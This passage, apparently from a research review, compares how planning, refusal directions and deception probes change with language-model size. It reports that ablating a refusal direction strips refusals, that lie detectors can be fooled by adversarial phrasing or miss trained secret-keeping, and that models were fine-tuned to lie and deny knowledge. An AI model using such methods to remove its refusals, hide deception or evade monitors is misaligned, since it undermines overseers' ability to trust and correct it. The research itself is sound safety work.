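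To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those of a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a substantial effect given how often they rhyme without intervention.

The test of backward planning gave a mostly negative result. If a model steered towards a new rhyme plans backward from it, the line it writes should lead up to that rhyme better than the original line does. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both lines and had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often for both lines. In the 8B and 14B models, the wording had changed by more than random variation, but the changes did not make the new rhyme more likely.

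A minority of couplets contained something closer to a short-range plan. For example, a feature for "night" was sometimes active in the 14B model before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued story fragments. They checked whether the word appeared, whether the text was coherent up to that point, and whether the model had changed the preceding words to suit the word. A story about a girl who saw a cat became one about a girl who saw "a cat in the night". Larger models produced the word and adapted the text more often, but even at 14B only about 10% of the outputs passed all three checks.

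### Signs of planning at 1B

Maar and colleagues concluded instead that implicit planning is universal and present from 1B parameters upwards. They tested 23 models of 1B to 32B from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, including base and chat versions. They could test this many because their method needs no transcoders.

The researchers chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-air", and computed the difference between a model's mean activations on first lines from one family and on first lines from another. They added 1.5 times this vector to the activations at a single token near the end of a new first line. In nearly every model, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model's second lines rhymed without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were the worst at rhyming.

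The researchers used a regeneration test to detect backward planning. Suppose a model has rhymed "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They delete the first line, which ends in "brick", and the word "trick", then ask the model to finish what is left. If it still produces a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance, the rest of the second line must lead towards that sound. They estimated chance from how often words from the other nine rhyme families appeared.

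Every model beat chance, including the 1B models. When the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, the line it wrote led towards that rhyme about as strongly as unsteered lines led towards the original one. In a separate test with questions, steering from "elephant" to "whale" also shifted the choice of article from "an" to "a" in all 23 models.

Planning scores generally rose with size within a family, and chat models scored higher than base models. Differences between families could outweigh both effects. For example, the chat version of Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly more often than the chat version of Qwen3 8B.

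### Why the two studies disagree

Maar and colleagues also found weaker planning in smaller models and regard their results as consistent with those of Hanna and Ameisen. The two teams disagree about the model size at which planning starts, and much of that disagreement comes from what each team counted as planning.

The regeneration test detects even a slight tendency above chance. It can also detect preparation of only the last two or three words, such as "in the night", which Hanna and Ameisen treat as local planning. Their own couplet test is less sensitive. It keeps the first line in the context and continues to steer the model towards the new rhyme. This may help the model find a rhyme in almost any line, and so hide a modest improvement in the wording.

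The two studies also use different thresholds for planning in the choice between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three models of 4B to 8B could answer, and they counted any shift in how often each article appeared as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen required "an" to be the model's top prediction. If steering raised a 1B model's probability of "an" from 5% to 20%, the model would meet Maar and colleagues' standard but not Hanna and Ameisen's. Maar and colleagues also did not control for direct effects of steering on the article. They built their steering vectors from questions whose answers begin with different articles, so the vectors may have contained information about the article itself.

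The studies also looked at different kinds of plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a particular word, whereas Maar and colleagues mostly steered models towards a whole family of rhymes. When they tried to make models choose between "light" and "night", steering changed the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge with size, which is closer to Hanna and Ameisen's view.

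In most of the 23 models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line, usually in the earlier layers. This raises a further doubt about whether steering shows planning, because the model has to rhyme with that word, and changing its representation is close to changing the prompt. A model that improvised every rhyme would respond in the same way. The case for planning at 1B therefore depends mostly on the regeneration test.

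### A jump at the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions directly. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced its activations at one position with those from the same line with "fear" as the last word. Then they checked whether the model's second line rhymed with "fear". A line break has no sound, so an effect there means the model has moved information about the rhyme to that position and uses it from there. The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers.

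| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama 3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |

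In Qwen3, the effect at the last word grows with each increase in model size. Part of that growth probably reflects better rhyming, since a model that seldom rhymes can't switch rhymes. In Gemma 3 and Llama 3, the effect levels off after the smallest model.

At the line break, only Gemma 3 27B shows a clear effect. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, the influence of the last word drops and that of the line break rises. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads, which together reproduced about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Each figure in the table comes from only five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, but a difference between 0% and 67% is too large for sampling error to explain.

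This looks like a jump somewhere between 12B and 27B, but something in the architecture or training must matter as well as size. Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma 2 9B at the line break, although it is older and smaller than Gemma 3 12B. Llama 3 shows no effect even at 70B. Google trained each of these sizes only once, so the jump could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

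A model can also plan without attending to the line break. When Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to it, the model still rhymed and wrote lines that led up to the rhyme, though it scored best on the regeneration test when both positions were available. The jump is therefore a change in how the model stores the rhyme, closer to a reorganisation of planning than to its first appearance.

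### Readable futures that are not plans

Several studies define planning more loosely, as the presence of information about later text. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt. The probes predicted features of the coming answer, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps or which animal would appear in a story. In four families of chat models, from 1.5B to 72B, the probes were more accurate on larger models than on smaller ones in the same family. This trend did not hold across families.

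This is good evidence that planning strengthens gradually up to 72B only if decodability is enough to show planning. Dong and colleagues did not test whether the models use the information, and they list that as a main question for future work.

Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning in the animal task. Their probes could often predict the animal, with the best scores in Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. Scores did not rise steadily with size in Qwen3, as the 14B model scored lower than the 8B. They then replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from another prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, and usually its choice did not change. The information may also have been present at other positions, which this experiment did not alter. But the stories also gave little sign of planning, since "a small,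 curious" could introduce many animals besides a fox.

Ma and Rui also found that models can contain information about a coming rhyme while making little use of it. In all three model families, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme better in larger models. The signal was clear in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, but replacing the activations at the line break had almost no effect.

A probe may also pick up what any careful reader could guess from the text so far. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, checked for this in 2,000 stories by four models of 24B to 32B parameters. Their probes predicted the type of event, such as a change in a relationship, at least four events ahead, but had a clear advantage over text-only predictors only for the next event. Steering changed the share of social events in stories by the 32B model OLMo 3.1, but had no comparable effect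 in Gemma 4 31B, where the probes had worked best.

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the looser definition, counting as planning whatever they can decode in advance, because this is easy to test without settling how a model works. From a paragraph break in Llama 3.2 3B, they recovered about as much information about the next paragraph as its first five tokens provide. This result is useful for monitoring, which requires only a prediction, but it offers little evidence on whether a 3B model plans.

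### Do traces come before reliable behaviour?

In Qwen3, planning does begin at a certain size, at least for the choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen counted the planning features that were active in sentences needing "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models had very few. The 4B and 8B models had many when they chose correctly and far fewer when they didn't, while the 14B model had many whether or not it chose correctly. The 4B and 8B models thus have a working mechanism that often fails to activate. Someone who looked inside them could have taken it as an early sign of what the 14B model does reliably. The near-absence of planning features below 4B is less certain, because the transcoders may have missed some.

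This pattern and the smooth rise in correct uses of "an" both suggest that planning develops gradually with size. The subtraction task looks more like a jump, from just under half of answers correct at 4B to all correct at 8B. But each answer is scored only as right or wrong, so a moderate rise in the probability of "is" on many similar sentences could produce the same result.

The size at which planning begins also depends on how a model is trained after pretraining. On the subtraction task, only the chat versions of Qwen3 learned to write "is" reliably. Even at 14B the base versions did not, although they could also work out the number. On "a" and "an", the base models did slightly better than the chat models. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to data, since later training emphasizes mathematics and the article task resembles ordinary text. A statement such as "planning begins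 at 8B" therefore holds only for a given task and training method.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning comes late because it is hard to learn, so a model first exhausts the easier ways to reduce its prediction error. Pretraining may also provide little incentive for planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model must continue from its own output, so its mistakes do affect later predictions. Frontier developers use a lot of reinforcement learning, so their models might plan further ahead than their size alone would suggest. This extrapolates from an untested hypothesis, and the plans in these experiments cover at most one line of verse, far less than a model would need to pursue a hidden goal through a long task.

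## Refusal: does it become more complex in larger models?

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, so refusal, unlike planning, is present in chat models of almost every size. Its internal form may still change with size, for instance from one direction that controls refusal to several separate mechanisms that jointly control it.

### One direction in 13 chat models

A refusal direction is a direction in the residual stream that controls whether a model refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one such direction was enough to control refusal in each of 13 chat models. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.8B to 72B parameters, including four sizes of Alibaba's original Qwen and three of Llama 2.

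For each model, "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" computed differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, then kept the candidate direction that best controlled refusal on separate examples. Removing that direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones too. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B answered a request for the health benefits of yoga by saying that yoga could be dangerous.

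The method returns one direction per model by design, so it would do so even in a model that had many.

### What a refusal cone is

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more directions, each of which had to meet two conditions. Adding more of the direction had to raise the chance of refusal steadily, and removing it had to stop the model refusing harmful requests while leaving its answers to harmless ones nearly unchanged. They then looked for regions in which every direction met both conditions.

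They call such a region a cone. In two dimensions, picture two arrows, b₁ and b₂, that start at the same point and stand at right angles. The cone is the quarter of the plane between them, and any arrow drawn inside it controls refusal. With n perpendicular arrows of length one, the cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,  where every λ is zero or more and at least one is above zero

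The definition excludes negative values of λ because they would point away from refusal along that arrow. A one-dimensional cone is a single refusal direction.

To see how many dimensions a model supports, Wollschläger and colleagues built cones of increasing dimension, drew 256 random directions from each, and measured how much removing each direction reduced refusal. They report cones of up to five dimensions across the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, although in Gemma 2 2B the results were much worse above four dimensions.

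In Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 14B, the weakest refusal directions in a cone became less effective as the cone's dimension rose. This happened at every size, but faster in the smaller models, so larger models appear to support cones of higher dimension. Because the effect fades gradually, the dimension assigned to a model depends on how many weak directions one accepts.

They point to the width of the residual stream as a plausible explanation. The stream is 1,536 numbers wide in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model, and a wider stream would have room for more distinct directions that all affect refusal.

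### A richer mechanism or more room

On that explanation, the larger model might have more directions that trigger the same refusal mechanism, without having more refusal mechanisms than the smaller model. For example, suppose the later layers determine refusal from a single weighted sum of the activations, w·h, and w points exactly midway between b₁ and b₂. Adding any direction from the quarter-plane raises the sum, so a cone of directions can induce refusal even though the later layers use only the direction w.

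Removal is a stricter test. If the refusal signal lies along w, removing w deletes all of it, but removing b₁ deletes only half. With n perpendicular directions spaced evenly around w, removing one deletes 1/n of the signal, or a fifth in a five-dimensional cone. Directions at the edge of a cone should therefore be the weakest, and adding dimensions should make them weaker still. Wollschläger and colleagues observed both effects. In this example, a cone's dimension would depend partly on how much of the signal must be removed to stop refusal, so a model that only just refuses could appear to have a more complex mechanism than one that refuses firmly.

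Five perpendicular directions fit easily into the smaller model's 1,536 dimensions, so a lack of dimensions can't be what limits it. Width might still matter because directions in a narrow stream overlap more with unrelated concepts, so removing one would do more damage to harmless answers. A five-dimensional cone also has more adjustable numbers in a wider stream, 7,680 in the 1.5B model and 25,600 in the 14B model, so some of the trend may come from a more flexible search.

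*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) offers indirect support for the idea of more room. It estimated effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial share of the variation in activations. On one set of prompts, this ranged from about 3 to 7 across eight base models and did not rise consistently with width. It also did not rise consistently with size within the Llama (8B to 70B), Qwen (14B to 72B) and Gemma (9B to 27B) families. The wider models had thousands of extra dimensions but did not consistently use more by this measure. However, the study did not examine refusal, and a few important refusal directions could have little effect on a measure of total variation.

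Tests by Wollschläger and colleagues show that perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which two directions count as independent only if removing one leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer.

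Several refusal directions approximately met this standard. Each had more effect than a random direction, though those found later in the search had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together reduced refusal more than removing one, which suggests that the directions affect different refusal mechanisms, even in a model this small. The researchers optimised every direction towards the same set of responses, which may have hidden further mechanisms.

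They drew no conclusion about whether the number of independent directions grows with size. Counting those directions would test complexity better than measuring cones. Comparing Qwen2.5 14B and 32B would also be useful because they have the same residual width. If width explains the trend, the two models should support cones of about the same dimension, even though the 32B model has more than twice as many parameters.

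### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a task they can't perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

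In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and crime were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). The directions for crime and incomplete questions were much less similar, at 0.40. Directions computed from different samples of the same category usually had a similarity above 0.95, so the differences between categories were not just sampling noise.

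Yet adding almost any of the eleven directions made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in similar proportions. The reason it gave for refusing depended on the direction. For example, when steered along the direction for incomplete questions, a model asked how to steal money replied that it didn't understand.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for a shared core. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal in each of three layers of Gemma. Any two lists from the same layer shared at least 73% of their features. Lists this long probably include many features with little connection to refusal, so the overlap may overstate the size of the core.

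They also removed each category's direction and measured how many refusals this prevented across all the categories. If every kind of refusal used the same direction, each of the eleven should work about equally well on all of them. Averaged over the eleven directions, with equal weight for refusals about content and refusals of unclear or impossible tasks, the share prevented was about 32% in Qwen 1.8B, 21% in Qwen 7B and 2% in Gemma 2 9B. (Some figures for individual directions differ between the paper's main text and its appendix.)

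Ten of the eleven directions had a narrower effect in Qwen 7B than in Qwen 1.8B, which fits refusal becoming more divided with size. But the drop from Qwen 7B to Gemma 9B was larger, although the two are close in size. The average for Llama 3 8B was about 27%, higher than for Qwen 7B, though its test used a different set of prompts. Model family therefore matters at least as much as size in this comparison, and the only evidence on size comes from two Qwen models trained once each.

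Directions computed from a mix of categories prevented more refusals on average in all four models, including Gemma. The categories must therefore share part of the mechanism, even where their separate directions have little effect on one another.

### How refusal training shapes the geometry

Training can change the geometry of refusal without a change in model size. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied the 1B OLMo 2 model and traced part of refusal's concentration in one direction to the repetitive way refusals begin.

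When a developer trains a model to begin a refusal with a particular token r, the gradient (the slope of the training loss) for the last layer's activations is

g = Wp − w_r

Here p contains the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, W holds one output vector for each possible token, and w_r is the vector for r. Training moves the activations against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", this part of the push is the same in every example, whereas varied openings spread the pushes over more directions.

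Labunets measured this spread with the stable rank. For a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, it is

(s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²

The stable rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and it rises as the variation spreads across more directions. For the opening tokens, it equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that use the most common opening. It is 1 if all refusals begin the same way, 2 if half of them use the most common opening, and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. The model's activations on harmful requests had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, far below that maximum of 16.

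In the most direct test, Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The training sets differed only in how many different tokens the refusals began with (1, 4, 8, 12 or 16). Labunets compared the copies once each refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings gave the activations a higher stable rank and made refusal harder to remove through a single direction. Labunets did not test removing several directions at once and warns that varied wording alone is unlikely to be a complete defence.

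The experiment used only one small model and a narrow task, but it isolates a cause, which the comparisons between sizes do not. It shows that a difference in how training examples begin can make refusal more concentrated in one model than in another with the same number of parameters.

Models within a family can also differ in how they phrase refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared how often refusals contained features such as an apology or an appeal to ethics. Llama 8B and 70B differed by only 2.4 percentage points on average, whereas Qwen3 8B and 32B differed by 8.7. Apologies or expressions of regret appeared in 14% of Qwen3 8B's refusals and 61% of Qwen3 32B's. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the 32B model went through supervised training and reinforcement learning, whereas the 8B model was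 distilled. If many of the 32B model's refusals begin with the same apology, its refusal geometry might be more concentrated than the 8B model's for reasons unrelated to size. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a size comparison of refusal cones would need to control for it.

### Presence, strength and form

Chat models across the whole range of sizes studied have a working refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found one in 13 models, and *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) found one in each of eight newer models, including Qwen3.5 at 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B and 27B. The newer paper used a different contrast, comparing prompts that had an added harmful word with the same prompts that had a neutral word instead. Moving activations along the resulting direction raised and lowered refusal in all eight models, while random directions of the same length had almost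 no effect.

The stage of training matters more than size. Labunets found little refusal and no working refusal direction in the base version of OLMo 2 1B. After supervised training on example conversations, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests in the test, and the direction worked. Removing the direction had a larger effect in later versions, although the direction had hardly changed.

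The evidence on strength depends on the measure. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that the AUROC for predicting refusal rose steadily with size, from 0.76 to 0.85 for a single direction and from 0.84 to 0.94 for a full probe. A direction that predicts refusal better does not necessarily have more control over the output. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the effect was similar in the original Qwen models at 7B, 14B and 72B. In Llama 2, the effect was weaker in the larger models when the developer's standard safety instructions preceded the request. Without those instructions, it was strongest at 7B and about equal at 13B and 70B. Ali and colleagues' finding that refusal steering weakens with size in Llama 2 may therefore not hold in other families.

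The clearest sign of a trend is in Qwen2.5, where larger models, up to 14B, support wider ranges of refusal directions. This could mean that the refusal mechanism becomes more complex, but the larger models' extra width or differences in training could also explain it. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, also already has several nearly independent directions. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of 70B and above, though they think richer or more redundant circuitry there might separate the directions further. Any claim that frontier models refuse through many separate mechanisms is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

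## Deception and truth: are they easier to read in larger models?

A lie is harder to recognise from a model's output than a refusal, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the claim or learned to repeat it as a reflex.

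Researchers who study truth and deception inside models have looked for at least four different things:

- A false statement: the text "Chicago is in Canada", whoever wrote it and for whatever reason.
- An instructed lie: the model knows where Chicago is, but its prompt tells it to give a wrong answer.
- A strategic lie: the model has a goal, such as winning a bluffing game, and makes up a falsehood to reach it.
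- A deceptive intention: the model aims to mislead someone, perhaps over a long task, even at moments when everything it writes is true.

A safety monitor would mainly need to catch strategic lies and deceptive intentions, but nearly all the comparisons between model sizes concern false statements and instructed lies.

### Truth directions in Llama 2

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made an early comparison of how Llama 2 represents truth at 7B, 13B and 70B. They ran simple statements through each model and examined the activations at the end of each statement. In the 7B model, when the statements compared two numbers, their activations grouped by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated, but the direction that pointed towards truth for "x is larger than y" pointed towards falsehood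 for "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, one direction pointed towards truth for both kinds of comparison.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features and larger ones represent more general concepts. In models of intermediate size, a probe may pick up a feature that correlates with truth for only some statements, such as how closely two words are associated. Because "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, such a probe could label both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true.

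To test whether the models use these directions, they asked the 13B and 70B models to label Spanish-English translations as true or false, and added a truth direction to the activations for false ones. They scored the effect as

(D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of the label "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The score is 0 if steering does nothing and 1 if the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does real truths. They also ran the reverse test, subtracting the direction from true statements. The table gives the results for difference-in-means directions.

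| Text used to find the direction | False to true, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 13B | True to false, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries, with negations | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons of both kinds | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The direction from statements about cities worked about equally well at both sizes, so the 13B model already uses something close to truth. The direction from number comparisons worked much better at 70B, which suggests that the larger model's representation of truth is more general. These results should be read with caution, because the direction in the last row changed many labels even though it came from text that was neither true nor false. This may be because true translations also tend to be likely text.

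Marks and Tegmark did not intervene on the 7B model, so it may have a working truth direction that they missed. They also left deception out of their definition of truth. A probe for false statements could respond as strongly when a model reads someone else's honest mistake as when the model itself is being deceptive.

### An apparent threshold in Qwen2.5

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, studied deception more directly. They reduced multiple-choice questions from MMLU to two options each and had each model write a short persuasive argument for the right or the wrong answer. They then used a probe to classify the argument as deceptive or not from the model's activations at the last token. They tested Qwen2.5 chat models of 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B, and two reasoning models of 1.5B and 7B distilled by DeepSeek.

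The probes performed at about chance at 1.5B and were 70% to 80% accurate from 7B upwards. On the 7B reasoning model they were over 90% accurate, although it is no larger than the ordinary 7B model. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

This looks like a threshold between 1.5B and 7B, but the smallest model was also worse at the task. An evaluator classed 66.5% of its responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. If the remaining arguments were honest but mislabeled, and half of all examples carried the label "deceptive", a probe that read deception perfectly would score about 83% at 1.5B and 90% at 14B. Noisy labels also make a probe harder to train, but they alone are unlikely to explain a score near chance. Boxo and colleagues also filtered out some arguments that did not follow the instructions, which should have reduced the noise.

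Gaps in the models' knowledge may matter more. The researchers screened the questions for suitability, but they don't describe checking whether each model knew the answers. A model that doesn't know the right answer isn't lying when it defends the wrong one. If a model knew half of the answers, even a perfect reading of its beliefs would identify only about 75% of the arguments correctly. The prompt's wording is the same for right and wrong options, so it gives no further help.

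### Counting deception directions

Boxo and colleagues also counted how many separate directions carry information about deception, using iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear probe, removed its direction from all the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating until a new probe did no better than chance. Each round counted as one direction. They found about 20 directions in Qwen2.5 3B and nearly 100 in both Qwen2.5 14B and the 7B reasoning model.

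A single mechanism can produce a high count. Suppose there is only one true direction, and each new probe finds it imprecisely, with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to whatever signal remains. Each round then removes 0.3², or 9%, of the remaining squared signal, so removing 90% of it takes about 24 rounds. With a similarity of 0.15, it takes about 101. A wider residual stream gives the probe more parameters to fit from the same examples, so its direction may be less precise and the count higher. Width alone can't explain the reasoning model's count, however, because the 14B model is wider and has a similar count.

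### Near-perfect scores at 1B

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found no such threshold. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, the prompt states that an app recommended age-inappropriate content to children. A company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no. A probe at the middle layer scored an AUROC of 0.981 in Llama 1B, 0.989 in 3B, 0.993 in 8B and 0.995 in 70B.

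This task is much easier. The prompt contains the relevant facts, so the model needs no outside knowledge, and "deceptive" means only that the answer contradicts the prompt. Stronger models wrote both answers, so the Llama models read the deceptive answers but did not produce them. Cundy and Gleave also found that the detector relies partly on wording and that adversarial phrasing can fool it.

The follow-up study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), covered five Llama models from 1B to 405B and six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. The detector's AUROC exceeded 0.98 in all eleven and tended to rise slightly with size, more clearly in Llama. These scores depend on training the detector on data similar to the test data. When the researchers trained it on a different set of lies and adjusted its threshold to catch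 90% of the deceptive answers, it wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful ones in Qwen3.

The detectors were also used during training to decide which answers needed careful review. After training, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected was 34% at 1B and 14% at 405B. Better detection explains only part of this difference, because the smaller models were more deceptive to begin with. A judge model classed around 80% of the smallest models' original answers as deceptive, but under 20% of the largest models'. Small models often make up facts that are not in the prompt, so some of this "deception" is probably confusion.

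### How one trend can look like a threshold or a ceiling

The difficulty of the task could reconcile these results. Suppose that a probe's scores for lies and for truths each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the averages of the two curves are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve. Where the curve is flat, a gain in d hardly changes the AUROC. The table converts Cundy and Gleave's scores to d, then subtracts 2.73 from each to imitate a harder task on which larger models gain just as much.

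| Llama model | AUROC measured on DolusChat | Implied d | AUROC on an imagined harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.981 | 2.93 | 0.56 |
| 3B | 0.989 | 3.24 | 0.64 |
| 8B | 0.993 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| 70B | 0.995 | 3.64 | 0.74 |

On the easy task, the 1B model looks almost as good as the 70B model. On the hard task, deception seems to become readable somewhere above 1B, much as it did in Boxo and colleagues' experiment. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and larger models may not improve equally on every task, but neither a threshold nor a ceiling is strong evidence about how the underlying representation grows.

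### Instructed lies in 31 models

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided the problem of missing knowledge by using only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then gave the model one of 64 prompts that encourage lying or one of 64 that encourage honesty. They tested 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The largest are far bigger than the models in most interpretability studies.

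All four lie detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. These correlations are with a general capability index, not with size, and they pool models from many families. Within Qwen3, the pattern is less regular. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers.

| Detector | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
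| Probe on the answer itself | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Classifier of replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Judge model reading the reasoning and answer | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Both probes improved up to 14B and did worse at 32B, the one size in the table that Alibaba did not distil from a larger model. That difference could explain the fall, but so could the decision threshold, which the researchers set on ordinary, honest text. If the threshold suits such text less well in one model, accuracy drops even if the activations separate lies equally well. The judge, which never saw the activations, also did better on larger models. Larger models may therefore lie more clearly, which would help a probe even if their internal representation of lying were no better.

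Model generation mattered more than size in some comparisons. The probe on the answer scored 0.89 in Qwen3.5 4B, well above its score in the older and much larger Qwen3 32B.

Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned models to keep secrets, which is closer to a lasting deceptive intention. One model assumed that the user was a woman, used that assumption when translating into French, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these trained lies for the probe on the answer, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "did you lie?" probe. The AUROC was 0.75 for both probes, so the activations still contained some information about whether the model was lying, but the thresholds no longer worked.

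All the secretive models had 27B parameters, so the experiment can't show whether trained lies become easier to detect with size. It is also biased, as the researchers acknowledge, because they relied on a model's written reasoning for evidence of what it believed when they labeled a statement as a lie. A model that hid its beliefs there too would not have qualified for the test.

### Prompt length as a false sign of lying

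Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, proposed a measure of deception that needs no labelled lies. It treats the activations at one layer as a table with one row per token, and asks how much of the table a few directions can describe. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the table's singular values, from largest to smallest, the residual rank is

1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

A higher value means more of the activity is outside the top eight directions. Nyoma found higher values for lies than for honest answers and interpreted the difference as a conflict between the model's internal knowledge and its output.

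But residual rank also depends on prompt length. A prompt of eight tokens or fewer always scores zero, because its table has at most eight singular values. Nyoma induced lies with role-play instructions, so those prompts were longer than the plain questions that produced honest answers. To control for this in Qwen2.5 1.5B, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:" until the lengths matched. The average score for lies was then 1.33 times the average for honest answers, down from 1.49 times, but the lie still scored higher on all 20 questions.

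Prompt length therefore explains about a quarter of the original gap, and possibly more. Repeating one word adds less variety to the activations than a role-play instruction does, so the padding may not have removed the whole effect. In a related test, a probe trained on Qwen2.5 and applied to Microsoft's Phi-3 fell from an AUROC of 0.96 to near 0 after padding. Nyoma could not tell whether prompt length had produced the original score or the padding itself had disrupted Phi-3.

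Nyoma argues that the signature strengthens with scale, but the evidence is weak. With role-play lies, the ratio was 1.41 in both Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B. A different test compared a model trained to lie after a trigger word with one trained only on wrong answers. In that test, the ratio rose from 2.15 to 2.29 between two sizes of GPT-2, but the trigger made the lying prompts longer there too.

*Rift* includes strategic lies. In a bluffing game, the models had to make the user believe something false and chose the falsehood themselves. The lie had a higher residual rank than the matching truthful answer in all 24 cases for Qwen2.5 7B and all 11 for Phi-3. Because these results cover only one model size from each family, they can't show whether the difference changes with size.

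### Lies that nobody asked for

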